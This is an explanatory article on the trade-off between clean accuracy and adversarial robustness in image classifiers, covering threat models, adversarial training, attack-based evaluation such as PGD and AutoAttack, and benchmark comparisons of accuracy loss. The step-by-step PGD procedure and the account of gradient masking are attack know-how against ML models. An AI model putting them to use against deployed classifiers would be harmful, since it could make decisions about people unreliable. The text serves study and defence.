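# Robustness and accuracy as measures of AI system quality, and the trade-off between them

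## What do accuracy and robustness each measure?

Accuracy is the share of cases that an AI system gets right under test conditions. Robustness is how well its performance holds when the inputs or the surrounding conditions change, either by chance or because an adversary changes them. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act lists the two separately among its requirements for high-risk systems, as Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. Researchers often study the two together because, in many experiments, raising one lowers the other, a pattern known as the robustness-accuracy trade-off. Most of those experiments use image classifiers, and the standard definitions come from research on image classification.

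### The classifier and its test set

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. In CIFAR-10, a dataset used in much of this research, the inputs are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and the ten classes include frogs, ships and trucks. A neural network computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. Standard training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss, a smooth stand-in for error, on a set of labelled examples.

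A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers test it on examples it wasn't trained on. In the usual procedure, described in *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), developers divide their data at random into training, validation and test sets. They fit candidate models to the training data, use the validation data to choose settings such as the learning rate, and hold the test data out until the end. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the finished model gets right.

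Clean accuracy is a good estimate of performance in use only if the data met in use resemble the test data. The textbook assumption is that all examples, in testing and in use, are drawn independently from the same distribution ("i.i.d.", independent and identically distributed). Checking this statistically takes vast datasets, and Freiesleben and Grote observe that developers mostly justify it from knowledge of the field instead. Two of their medical cases show how the assumption can fail. One model had matched certified ophthalmologists at grading diabetic eye disease, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the clinics had taken them in poor light. Another model diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by clues unrelated to the lungs, such as hooks at the edges of the images. A random split puts such clues in both the training and test sets, so relying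 on them does not lower the model's test accuracy.

### Clean error, boundary error and robust error

Write f for the classifier, x for an image and y for its correct class. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The clean error is the probability that the classifier gets a randomly drawn image wrong:

C(f) = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

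Clean accuracy is one minus this. To define error under attack, one first has to fix which changes to the image are allowed. That statement is the threat model. A change δ is another list of 3,072 numbers, added to the image, and two kinds of limit on it are common. The pixel-wise limit (ℓ∞ in the literature) lets every number move by at most ε:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The Euclidean limit (ℓ2) restricts the total length of the change:

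√(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ) ≤ ε

On CIFAR-10, the usual pixel-wise limit is 8/255, about 3% of the range, and the usual Euclidean limit is 0.5. Under the pixel-wise limit, an attacker can shift all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 each. That change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. Under the Euclidean limit, the attacker can move a single number by half its range or every number by a little over 2/255. Researchers choose these limits so that an image's correct class should stay the same after any permitted change, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*.

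An allowed change that makes the classifier wrong turns the image into an adversarial example. The robust error, or adversarial error, is the probability that at least one such change exists:

R(f) = P[ f(x + δ) ≠ y for some allowed δ ]

Robust accuracy is one minus this: the share of images that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. Finally, the boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right as they stand but wrong after some allowed change:

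B(f) = P[ f(x) = y, but f(x + δ) ≠ y for some allowed δ ]

The name comes from the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another. These are images on the correct side of the boundary but within reach of it. The three quantities obey an identity that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) state in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced the training method TRADES:

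R(f) = C(f) + B(f)

The allowed changes include making no change, so every image that the classifier already gets wrong counts towards the robust error. The classifier gets every other image in the robust error right as it stands but wrong after some allowed change, which is the definition of boundary error. No image belongs to both groups, so the robust error is the sum of the ordinary error and the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues work with two classes, but the same argument holds for any number of classes.

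Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy, and a model can lower its robust error either by making fewer mistakes on clean inputs or by keeping its decision boundary further from the inputs it classifies correctly. A trade-off arises when moving the boundary this way causes more mistakes on clean inputs.

### Attack, noise and distribution shift

Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, so an image counts as wrong if even one change makes the model misclassify it. Random noise, blur, fog and similar changes need a different measure because nobody chooses them to do harm. Croce and colleagues score these "common corruptions" by averaging accuracy over all types and severities. If a model classifies nine out of ten noisy versions of an image correctly, the image contributes 0.9 to such an average but 0 to a worst-case count. Blur and fog are also usually visible, while the small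 changes made in an attack usually are not.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. It changes the whole supply of images, not just single images. In Freiesleben and Grote's example of a model that detects COVID-19 in X-rays, new cameras, different room lighting or a different mix of patients can all shift the distribution. The link between symptoms and disease can change too. A dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020, but less so by the end of 2022, after several mutations. A model trained on symptoms from 2020 would then make mistakes even on patients who looked just like its training cases. A model's own predictions can also cause a shift, as when loan applicants learn what a credit-scoring model responds to and adjust their behaviour.

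Researchers test robustness to distribution shift by measuring ordinary accuracy on a second dataset that differs from the original test set in a known way. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues use CIFAR-10.1, a newly sampled test set, and CINIC-10, whose images come from another source. A model that is more accurate on the original test set is often more accurate on the shifted one as well, so a raw score on shifted data reflects both the model's general accuracy and its robustness to the shift. Effective robustness isolates the second by measuring how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its accuracy on the original test set predicts. If models with 90% accuracy on the original set typically reach 80% on the shifted one, a model that scores 90% and 84% has an effective robustness of four percentage points.

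Owotogbe and colleagues warn that evidence of robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to every other type. They think a robustness claim must name the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the pass mark.

### What must stay stable, and under which changes

Freiesleben and Grote arrive at a similar list by way of philosophy of science, and they offer it as a general definition. It has four parts. The *target* is the thing that must stay stable. The *modifier* is the thing that changes. The *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. A target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D, with tolerance α, if for every setting m in D

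d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

where d measures the distance between two states of the target, and "do(M = m)" means that someone sets the modifier to m, rather than merely finding it there. The definition is causal in this sense. It concerns what would happen to the target if somebody intervened.

Two very different robustness claims fit the scheme. A hospital might want the accuracy of its X-ray model (target) to fall by no more than three points (tolerance) when the scanner changes (modifier) to any of the six it owns (domain). In an attack test on one image, the target is the correct answer, the modifier is the pixel values, the domain is every change within ε, and the tolerance is zero. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model gets right and that also pass this attack test. Although both claims are about robustness, meeting one is no evidence that a model meets the other.

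Freiesleben and Grote also ask whether the concept of robustness is needed, or whether it reduces to generalisation. In the standard sense, a model generalises if it has low error on unseen data from the same distribution as its training data, so generalisation describes a model in a static environment. The retinopathy model generalised in this sense, and its weakness appeared only when the lighting changed. This seems a strong argument that such generalisation is not sufficient for robustness.

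A defender of the reduction can appeal instead to "out-of-distribution" generalisation, meaning low error on data from a different distribution. The two philosophers object that this notion does not specify which distribution the model should generalise to, or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. This is the weaker of their two objections, because anyone could add those specifications, and the result would look much like their own definition with performance as the target. Their stronger objection is that robustness can have targets besides performance. Suppose a bank's software explains a loan refusal by the applicant's income, but cites the postcode instead after a negligible change to the application. The explanation is not robust, even if every decision stays the same and is correct.

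Robustness also differs from uncertainty. An uncertainty estimate weights each scenario by how likely it is, whereas robustness counts every scenario in the domain equally. A rare scenario with a terrible result can therefore invalidate a robustness claim while barely changing the uncertainty estimate.

### One test set, three classifiers

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes. Model A gets 960 of them right, and 20 right under a strong attack. Model B gets 880 right, and 540 under the same attack. A third classifier always answers "frog". It gets the 100 frogs right with or without the attack, since no change to an image can alter its answer.

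| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ clean | Clean error + boundary error = robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 4% + 94% = 98% |
| Model B | 88.0% | 54.0% | 61.4% | 12% + 34% = 46% |
| Constant guesser | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 90% + 0% = 90% |

Each of the first three columns has a different winner. The order is A, B, guesser by clean accuracy and B, guesser, A by robust accuracy. The guesser is correctly placed ahead of model A on robust accuracy, even though A has 96% clean accuracy, because robust accuracy describes what happens when an attacker alters every image. In that situation, the guesser would give 100 correct answers and model A would give 20.

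The ratio of robust to clean accuracy instead ranks the guesser first with a perfect score, then B, then A. This ratio measures only stability, because dividing by clean accuracy removes the information about how many answers were correct to begin with. Boundary error on its own has the same defect, since the guesser's is zero. A ranking by stability alone therefore puts a classifier that has learned nothing at the top. Robust accuracy avoids this because an answer must be both correct and stable to count.

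Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes three quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the prediction for the original input equals the true class. "Robustness accuracy" is the probability that the prediction for the changed input equals the true class. "Prediction-change robustness" is the probability that the predictions for the changed and original inputs are the same, whether or not they are correct. The guesser scores 10%, 10% and 100% on these measures, respectively. Liu says that authors often confuse such definitions, and that some claims in the literature contradict each other only because of this confusion.

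Freiesleben and Grote's definition belongs with the third of these quantities. With accuracy as the target, the guesser satisfies it even at a tolerance of zero, because its accuracy is 10% both before and after the change. They recognise the problem and add that an analysis of robustness is only meaningful once a model generalises sufficiently well, but the definition itself does not imply this condition. A claim that a system is "robust" in their sense therefore needs to be reported with the system's accuracy.

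In a two-class toy problem from Zhang and colleagues, a classifier that always guesses the same class has a lower robust error than the classifier that makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs. Adversarial training can also turn a real network into a constant guesser.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training is training on the worst allowed version of each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows. Let θ stand for the network's weights and L(θ, x, y) for its loss on image x with correct class y. Standard training looks for

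min over θ of the average of L(θ, x, y)

and adversarial training looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack that holds the weights fixed and finds the image change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training itself, which holds the changes fixed and finds weights that do well on the changed images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, where each pixel can change by at most 8/255, the two steps alternate as follows.

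1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the limit to each.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, that is, how the loss would respond to a small move in each of them.
3. Move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Where the total change now exceeds the limit, cut it back to the limit.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
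5. Compute the gradient of the loss on the changed images with respect to the weights, adjust the weights to lower the loss, and go on to the next batch.

Steps 1 to 4 make up an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), where "projected" refers to the cutting back in step 3. Training with PGD takes much more computation than standard training, because each weight update needs eight gradient computations instead of one.

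Step 5 needs justification because adjusting the weights may make a different change the worst one. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. Under its assumptions, the gradient at the worst change gives a direction for adjusting the weights that also lowers the maximum loss. The assumptions do not strictly hold for their networks, which are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental, because the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different changes, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD.

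The quality of the inner attack matters a great deal. When the network was trained with a large limit and a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, instead of PGD, it overfitted to the narrow set of examples that this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. The size of the network also matters. Small networks that could learn the task under standard training predicted one fixed class for every image under PGD training, like the constant guesser in the example above.

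### Why the figure depends on the attack

Robust accuracy is defined over all allowed changes to an image, which are too many to test. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient method is known. Researchers instead run an attack that searches for a harmful change. If the attack finds one, the model fails on that image, but if it doesn't, either none exists or the attack was too weak to find it. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Certification methods, which prove that no harmful change exists, give lower bounds, but these are often far below the true value.

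Measured robustness can vary widely with the attack, even when a network's weights stay the same. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 86.0% against PGD examples made on a copy of the network that had only had standard training. When the attacker could use the network's own gradients, accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

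Reporting robust accuracy next to clean accuracy has since become standard practice, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes the results as particularly sensitive to how the attack is configured. Croce and Hein (2020) examined the causes in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. One cause is PGD's fixed step size, which may not suit the model. Another is the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient becomes so small when a network is extremely confident in the correct class that a computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause it, without changing any of the network's answers. Against one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, an attack based on cross-entropy reduced accuracy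 only to 79.67%, while the best combination of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses the scores to decide which to keep. It needs no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. AutoAttack counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

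Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without a random component and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and thirty points for eight. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for the network it came from, but not for defences in general.

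RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It admits only models that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and do not solve an optimisation problem while answering, because models that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without being more robust. Its founders acknowledge that these rules introduce some bias in which defences appear. For each model, the leaderboard shows the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and any lower figure that another attack has achieved. The last figure is included for cases like one model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5% and Square Attack, restarted 30 times, reduced to 7.4%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, across four tracks. CIFAR-10 has one track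 for each kind of limit, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of image in 100 classes) has one at 8/255, and the much larger ImageNet collection has one at 4/255.

Critics have questioned the choice of limits more than the attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because it alters images so much that even simple algorithms detect nearly all the altered images. This objection concerns how well the threat model represents real attackers. It affects the comparison of two models under the same threat model only if a different limit would reverse their ranking.

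A model's robustness ranking can depend on the size of change permitted. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as a curve that shows robust accuracy for every size of change. The curve starts at clean accuracy, where the permitted change is zero, and falls from there. Two models' curves can cross, so that one leads at the standard limit and the other beyond it. When Scionis and colleagues varied the Euclidean limit, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Some of that movement is to be expected, because some models were trained against Euclidean changes and others against other kinds. Scionis and colleagues also object that AutoAttack gives no indication of how close it comes to the worst case, so they compared it with a larger pool of attacks. Under the pixel-wise limit, on each of the 30 models, AutoAttack achieved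 at least 98% of what the whole pool achieved, averaged over the sizes of change.

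## How much accuracy do adversarially trained models lose?

On CIFAR-10, at the usual per-pixel perturbation limit of 8/255, an adversarially trained network is typically about eight percentage points less accurate on clean images than a standard network of the same kind. The best recent models lose much less, and models for CIFAR-100 lose more. The gap also depends heavily on the standard model chosen for comparison.

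### The first measurements

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide and a narrow network on CIFAR-10, each once with standard training and once with adversarial training. The wide network's clean accuracy was 95.2% after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points. The narrow network, a tenth as wide, fell from 92.7% to 79.4%, a loss of 13.3 points. It was also slightly less robust, with 43.7% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD compared with the wide network's 45.8%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the loss was under half a point (99.2% to 98.8%), even though the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3 of its range.

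Adversarial training can also lower a model's accuracy without making it robust. Training the wide network against the one-step attack lowered its clean accuracy to 90.3% and left it defenceless against PGD.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained versions of one CIFAR-10 network with different limits on how much an attack could change each pixel, then attacked each version at the limit used in its training.

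| Limit per pixel | Clean accuracy | Loss (points) | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 92.20% | – | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 2.56 | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 5.66 | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 12.63 | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Each doubling of the limit slightly more than doubled the loss. Euclidean limits produced the same pattern, with a loss of 0.4 points at a limit of about 0.08, 3.8 points at 0.31 and 16.5 points at 1.25. A figure for the accuracy lost to adversarial training therefore means little without the threat model. Even at 2/255, the standard network had almost no robust accuracy, so adversarial training added a great deal of protection for a fairly small loss of clean accuracy.

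To test whether the loss arises only because the network never trains on unmodified images, Tsipras and colleagues made half of each training batch clean. This moved the network along the trade-off but did not remove it. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.57% to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%.

Adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy. Many researchers had expected this in general, because developers routinely add altered copies of images to the training data to teach a network what to ignore, and adversarial training adds the most confusing copies. Tsipras and colleagues found this benefit when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST and less so on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet with broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". As they added training images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks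 became less accurate on clean images than the standard ones. On the full MNIST set, though, training at the smallest limits did no harm, with a clean accuracy of 99.36% at a limit of 0.1 against 99.31% for standard training. They argue that a shortage of data does not explain the loss on larger datasets, and they support this with a theorem about a constructed example.

### 186 robust models compared with standard ones

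These early experiments compare a few networks with their own standard versions. Most later papers on adversarial training instead compare the new model's clean and robust accuracy with that of earlier robust models, so readers can't see how accurate a standard model would have been. Bunzel built VanillaBench to supply the missing comparison ("vanilla" is the field's word for a model with standard training). It subtracts the accuracy of several standard baselines from the clean accuracy of each of the 186 robust models on RobustBench.

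Three baselines come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results: the best standard model on the dataset, the median one, and the best one published by the year of the robust model. Another baseline is the standard accuracy of the robust model's architecture, or of a similar architecture if nobody has published a figure for the exact one. The table gives the mean losses in percentage points, with the number of exact matches in brackets.

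| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against best standard model | Against median standard model | Against same or similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel-wise 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, pixel-wise 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |
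| ImageNet, pixel-wise 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) |

On average, adversarially trained models lose accuracy on every track and against every baseline. The average loss is smallest under the Euclidean limit, which permits much smaller changes, and largest on CIFAR-100, where a network has to separate 100 classes using images of the same small size.

The ten most robust models on each track lose less accuracy than the average entry. Compared with the best standard model, they lose 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the pixel-wise limit, 5.7 under the Euclidean limit, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. These models are mostly newer and larger, and many had more training data, so they improved on both measures at once. This is consistent with a trade-off when researchers hold such resources fixed and train for more robustness, as in the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues.

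Bunzel reports two cases in which a robust model is more accurate than its matched baseline, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under the Euclidean limit and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. Neither is good evidence that the model gained robustness without losing accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model, which has a clean accuracy of 95.74%, is a WideResNet-70-16, an image network with 70 layers and sixteen times the usual width. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for that architecture and used the 95.34% of a smaller one, the WideResNet-40-8. Another smaller network, the WideResNet-28-10, reaches 96.0%, which is 0.26 points above the robust model. The count of two is also too low, since Bunzel's text puts the most robust model on the same track 0.17 points above the same substitute. In all nine exact matches on this track, the robust model is less accurate than its baseline, by at least 0.84 points.

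The ImageNet case has a direct match, but the margin is tiny. Croce and colleagues evaluate ImageNet models on 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of almost 0.6 points at an accuracy near 80%.

### Why the baseline changes the answer

On CIFAR-10 under the pixel-wise limit, robust models lose a mean of 12.0 points of accuracy compared with the best standard model, and 7.6 points compared with a standard model of matched architecture. The best standard model is 99.5% accurate. Robust models mostly use wide residual networks, and their matched baselines have a median accuracy of 96.0%. Roughly four of the twelve points therefore reflect differences in architecture and training data between standard models, and a developer who chose a wide residual network would lose them even without adversarial training.

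Which figure to use depends on the decision. A researcher who wants to know what adversarial training does to a network needs the 7.6-point figure. A company that would otherwise deploy the best available classifier faces a loss closer to twelve points, because no adversarially trained version of that classifier is available and getting robustness today also means using a weaker architecture. Bunzel makes a similar point with a hypothetical robust model at 84% accuracy. If a standard model would have reached 86%, a business might treat the difference as an insurance premium, but a ten-point loss could make the model unusable.

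The choice of comparison matters even more on ImageNet, where the loss is 17.9 points against the best standard model and 9.5 against the median. The best standard model, CoCa, has an accuracy of 91.0%. Its developers pretrained it on billions of images and captions from outside ImageNet, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no additional data. Much of the 17.9 points must come from this difference in data and scale.

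VanillaBench also has baselines restricted to models without extra data, but the best restricted figures are no fairer than the unrestricted ones, because the two are equal on every track. On ImageNet, both are CoCa's 91.0%. The filter clearly failed here. It relies on a Papers with Code label that Bunzel admits may be imperfect.

### How reliable are the matched figures?

The comparison by architecture comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but about half of its baselines are proxies. VanillaBench has a baseline for 184 of the 186 models, and for 94 of these Bunzel used a related architecture. On CIFAR-10 the proxies make little difference. The exact matches give a slightly larger loss, 7.9 points instead of 7.6 under the pixel-wise limit and 4.0 instead of 3.5 under the Euclidean one. One would expect a larger loss if the 95.34% substitute for the WideResNet-70-16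 is too low.

The CIFAR-100 figure appears to mistakenly use a CIFAR-10 accuracy as its baseline. Bunzel places the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its proxy. That puts the proxy at 95.34%, which is the accuracy of the WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%, and the best standard model of any kind reaches 96.08%. The largest matched loss on the CIFAR-100 track, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same mistake, because RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 there with a clean accuracy of 60.86%, which is 34.48 points below 95.34%.

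Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 entries use this architecture, alone or as part of an ensemble. If all nine had the 95.34% baseline, replacing it with 80.75% would lower the mean loss from 17.5 points to about 14.0. The mean loss for the ten exact matches is also 14.0 points, so 14.0 is the better figure to quote for CIFAR-100.

Differences in training recipe are harder to correct for. Two networks with the same architecture can differ by several points of accuracy depending on how long they train and how their developers alter the training images. For ImageNet, Bunzel took most baselines from a public collection that offers both original and improved recipes. He chose the original ones, while many robust models had newer recipes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes three robust ImageNet networks that trained for 300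 passes over the data with strong image alterations, and a fourth with a shorter and simpler schedule. Where a robust model had the better recipe, the matched loss understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

Extra data biases the comparison in the same direction, because some of the robust models trained on additional or generated images and the matched standard networks didn't. RobustBench labels about a quarter of the robust models on CIFAR-10 (pixel-wise) and CIFAR-100 as using additional training data. These labels don't count generated images, so RobustBench lists the current CIFAR-10 leader as having no extra data although it trained on 300 million synthetic images.

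A few entries arguably should not be in the averages. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the pixel-wise track have a robust accuracy below 1.5%, so their defences failed, and their clean accuracies of 89% to 94% don't measure accuracy given up for robustness. A small network at the other extreme has a clean accuracy of 44.73%, which is 54.8 points below the best standard model and the largest loss on the track. Its designers could prove 32.24% of its answers robust. Neither the four failed defences nor this network has much effect on a mean over 98 models.

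The matched losses on CIFAR-10 seem to describe published models accurately to within about a point. They are less reliable as a measure of the loss that adversarial training causes. The paired experiments by Mądry and colleagues and by Tsipras and colleagues measure that better, because the models in each pair shared an architecture and data. Their losses at 8/255 are in the same range as the matched losses, at 7.9 points for Mądry and colleagues' wide network and 12.6 for the network Tsipras and colleagues used.

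### Has the loss become smaller?

The accuracy gap between robust and standard models narrowed between 2019 and 2024. In Bunzel's yearly averages, robust CIFAR-10 models trailed the best standard model of the time by 12.4 percentage points in 2019, 14.9 in 2020, 6.3 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024. On ImageNet, the gap fell from 25.0 points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024. The 2018 figures are not a usable starting point because the surviving Papers with Code list gives 93.57% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy of that year, which is lower than Mądry and colleagues had already reached with standard training in 2017.

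Robust accuracy rose along with clean accuracy. On RobustBench, Mądry and colleagues' model has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, while the current leader, a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, has 93.68% and 73.71%. The table shows the leader on each track, with figures from Croce and colleagues. Models are ranked by their lowest robust accuracy under any attack tried against them.

| Track | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against best standard model (points) |
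|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel-wise 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, pixel-wise 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 20.9 |
| ImageNet, pixel-wise 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 12.4 |

VanillaBench has different leaders on some tracks because it ranks models by AutoAttack alone. Its top model on CIFAR-10 had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the model's design later lowered this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack lowered a related model's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, according to RobustBench.

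On clean CIFAR-10 images, the leading model under the pixel-wise limit is 2.3 points less accurate than a standard WideResNet-28-10 (96.0%), and the leader under the Euclidean limit is 0.5 points less accurate. Both leaders are larger networks than the WideResNet, so these gaps probably understate the accuracy lost. Some ensembles that combine a standard network with a robust one are more accurate on clean images than the pixel-wise leader, at about 95.2% under the same limit. The ImageNet leader, a large vision transformer called Swin-L, is more accurate than the leaderboard's standard ResNet-50 (76.52%), which shows that a better architecture can compensate for the loss. However, a standard network with a modern architecture would be more accurate than both.

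It is much harder to say whether the loss has shrunk since 2024, because copies of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tables from spring 2026 contain no model from 2025 or 2026. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues still chose a Swin-L from 2023 as a state-of-the-art robust model. They report 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy for it, slightly above RobustBench's figures, but they tested it on a sample of only 1,000 images.

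Newer results from outside the leaderboard are mixed. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a toolkit for training robust image models, reports 75.05% clean accuracy for its best ImageNet model, no improvement on the 2024 leaders. *Robust Alignment* (2026) presents a training method that raises both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, but it compares the method with earlier kinds of adversarial training. It omits the comparison with standard training, an omission Bunzel complains about, and a method can beat earlier adversarial training on both measures while its clean accuracy is still several points below that of standard training.

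The most favourable result is for a version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. CLIP can classify an image without training on the particular classes, by finding the class name that fits the image best. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes ΔCLIP, which was trained adversarially from the start of pretraining instead of only after it. Its clean accuracy over a broad range of datasets matched or exceeded that of OpenAI's CLIP and of an open reproduction. If adversarial training on enough varied data does not reduce accuracy, the losses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet could be partly due to the small size of those datasets. But OpenAI's model was trained on a private collection of images, so the two models' training data differed, and a standard model trained on ΔCLIP's data might have been more accurate than either.

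Other robust versions of CLIP still lose accuracy. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) used 13 image datasets to test models protected against attacks on both images and text. These models did much better than the original models under attack but lost some accuracy on clean images.

### Does the loss fall evenly?

An average loss of eight points on CIFAR-10 could mean eight points in each of the ten classes, or forty points in two classes and none in the other eight. RobustBench and VanillaBench list one clean accuracy per model, which doesn't show how the loss is distributed across classes.

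The loss of accuracy is probably uneven across classes. The last layer of a network adds a different fixed amount to each class's score, which makes the network more likely to predict some classes than others. Mądry and colleagues found that these amounts varied far more between classes in their MNIST networks after adversarial training. Two adversarially trained networks with different random starting weights developed very similar patterns, so the variation is unlikely to be an accident of training. They suggest that some classes are especially easy to attack, so the network learns to predict them more cautiously. If so, accuracy on clean images should fall most for those classes. The small networks that ended up predicting the same class for every image are the extreme case.

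In a system that makes decisions about people, such a pattern could mean that most of the additional errors affect one group. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 380 papers, lists fairness among the properties that methods for improving robustness can damage. The MNIST inspection does not show how large the differences between classes are on photographs, so a developer would need to measure each class's accuracy before and after adversarial training.

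The loss also varies widely with the kind of image. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard model got 74.4% right, and three adversarially trained models got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. On clean images, the same three trail the standard model by only five to ten points. Fog is an exception, since adversarial training helps on average across the benchmark's common corruptions.

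Robust versions of CLIP show a similar spread in accuracy loss. TeCoA and FARE adapt the finished model with a short period of adversarial training. The adapted models seem to perform well enough on ImageNet itself, but *Double Visual Defense* reports that accuracy drops by about 50 points for TeCoA and 45 for FARE on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard classifiers find difficult. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, the drop is about 30 points.

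## Among models trained in the ordinary way, are the more accurate ones less robust?

More accurate models are usually not less robust to natural distribution shifts. On most of the shifted test sets that researchers have tried, the models with the highest clean accuracy also do best. For adversarial attacks, the evidence conflicts. The comparison is also less informative, because almost every model with standard training fails under a strong attack, whatever its clean accuracy.

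### Attacks on ImageNet networks

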